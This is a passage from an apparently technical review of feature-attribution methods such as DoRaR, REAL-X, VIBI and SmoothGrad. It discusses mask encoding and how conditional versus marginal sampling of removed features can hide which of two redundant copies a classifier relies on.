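| REAL-X | 25.4% |
| LIME | 21.0% |
| Guided Feature Inversion | 13.3% |
| VIBI | 0% |

VIBI's own predictor was 97% accurate although none of its selected features came from the altered part, which is strong evidence of mask encoding. The comparison between REAL-X and DoRaR is more relevant to the information left in unselected features. One altered segment may be enough to recognize an altered recording. If so, the other three are redundant, and scoring only the selected part gives the selector little incentive to find them. REAL-X's 25.4% is about what one correct segment in four would give. DoRaR's figure corresponds to about three in four, which is consistent with its losses on the remainder pushing the selector to find the rest. The difference could have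 other causes, because the two methods also fill gaps and train the predictor differently.

SmoothGrad, which averages the classifier's gradients over noisy copies of the input, did slightly better than DoRaR even though it scores neither part. But it took 29 seconds for 100 MNIST images, compared with 0.17 seconds for DoRaR. No other group appears to have published a test of DoRaR since 2023.

### When a removed copy comes back

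Ellinson and colleagues consider conditional sampling the ideal way to fill in unselected features because it keeps the filled inputs realistic. But when a researcher removes the selected part to test whether it was necessary, a realistic fill-in can restore what was removed.

Suppose again that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies of the answer and that the network uses only $x_1$, giving probability 0.95 to the answer that matches it. If the researcher removes $x_1$, conditional sampling restores the same value, because $x_2$ determines it. The table shows the average probability that the network then gives to its original answer.

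| Removed | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| $x_2$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither copy looks necessary under conditional sampling. Marginal sampling correctly identifies $x_1$, but half of its draws create inputs that never occur in the data. Like a constant fill, it also misses both copies when either one is enough for a network to output 1.

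This limitation applies to conditional sampling in general. When the set of features is fixed in advance, exact conditional sampling produces only inputs that can occur in the data. Two networks that agree on all such inputs get the same result for every removal, even if one uses $x_1$ and the other uses its copy, $x_2$. The test therefore can't show which copy a network uses.

When two features are imperfect copies of each other, conditional sampling shows only part of the effect of removing one. The two noisy copies in the earlier example agree 74% of the time. If the network uses only $x_1$ and gives its answer a probability of 0.9, removing $x_1$ lowers that probability by 0.40 on average under marginal sampling but by only 0.31 under conditional sampling.

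Photographs contain many such partial copies. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier recognizes a freight car with a probability of 0.832. A gray patch over part of the car lowers this to 0.391. When a generative network fills the same patch, it completes the car from the visible parts, and the probability drops less. The smaller drop is the right result for judging whether the patch adds anything to the rest of the photograph, but it is misleading about whether the classifier used the patch.

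Removing both copies together partly solves the problem, because conditional sampling can then no longer infer either copy from the other. A loss on the remainder rewards removing both, but a search that removes one feature at a time gets no signal from the first removal. FIDO's destroying aim could avoid this difficulty, because its search starts by removing each pixel with probability one half, so a quarter of the draws remove both members of a given pair. The resulting explanation would contain both copies, including the one the network ignores.

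DoRaR fills gaps by marginal sampling, but its generators can undo the effect of this sampling. If the selector keeps $x_1$, $G_2$ can learn to copy $x_2$ into the empty place, so the remainder still predicts perfectly. If the selector keeps $x_2$, $G_1$ can copy it into the place of $x_1$, and the network still predicts correctly. Qin and colleagues list DoRaR among the methods that produce different explanations for different models. But if two networks each use a different copy, the selector's loss would be the same whichever copy it keeps, so training would not favor the one the network uses.
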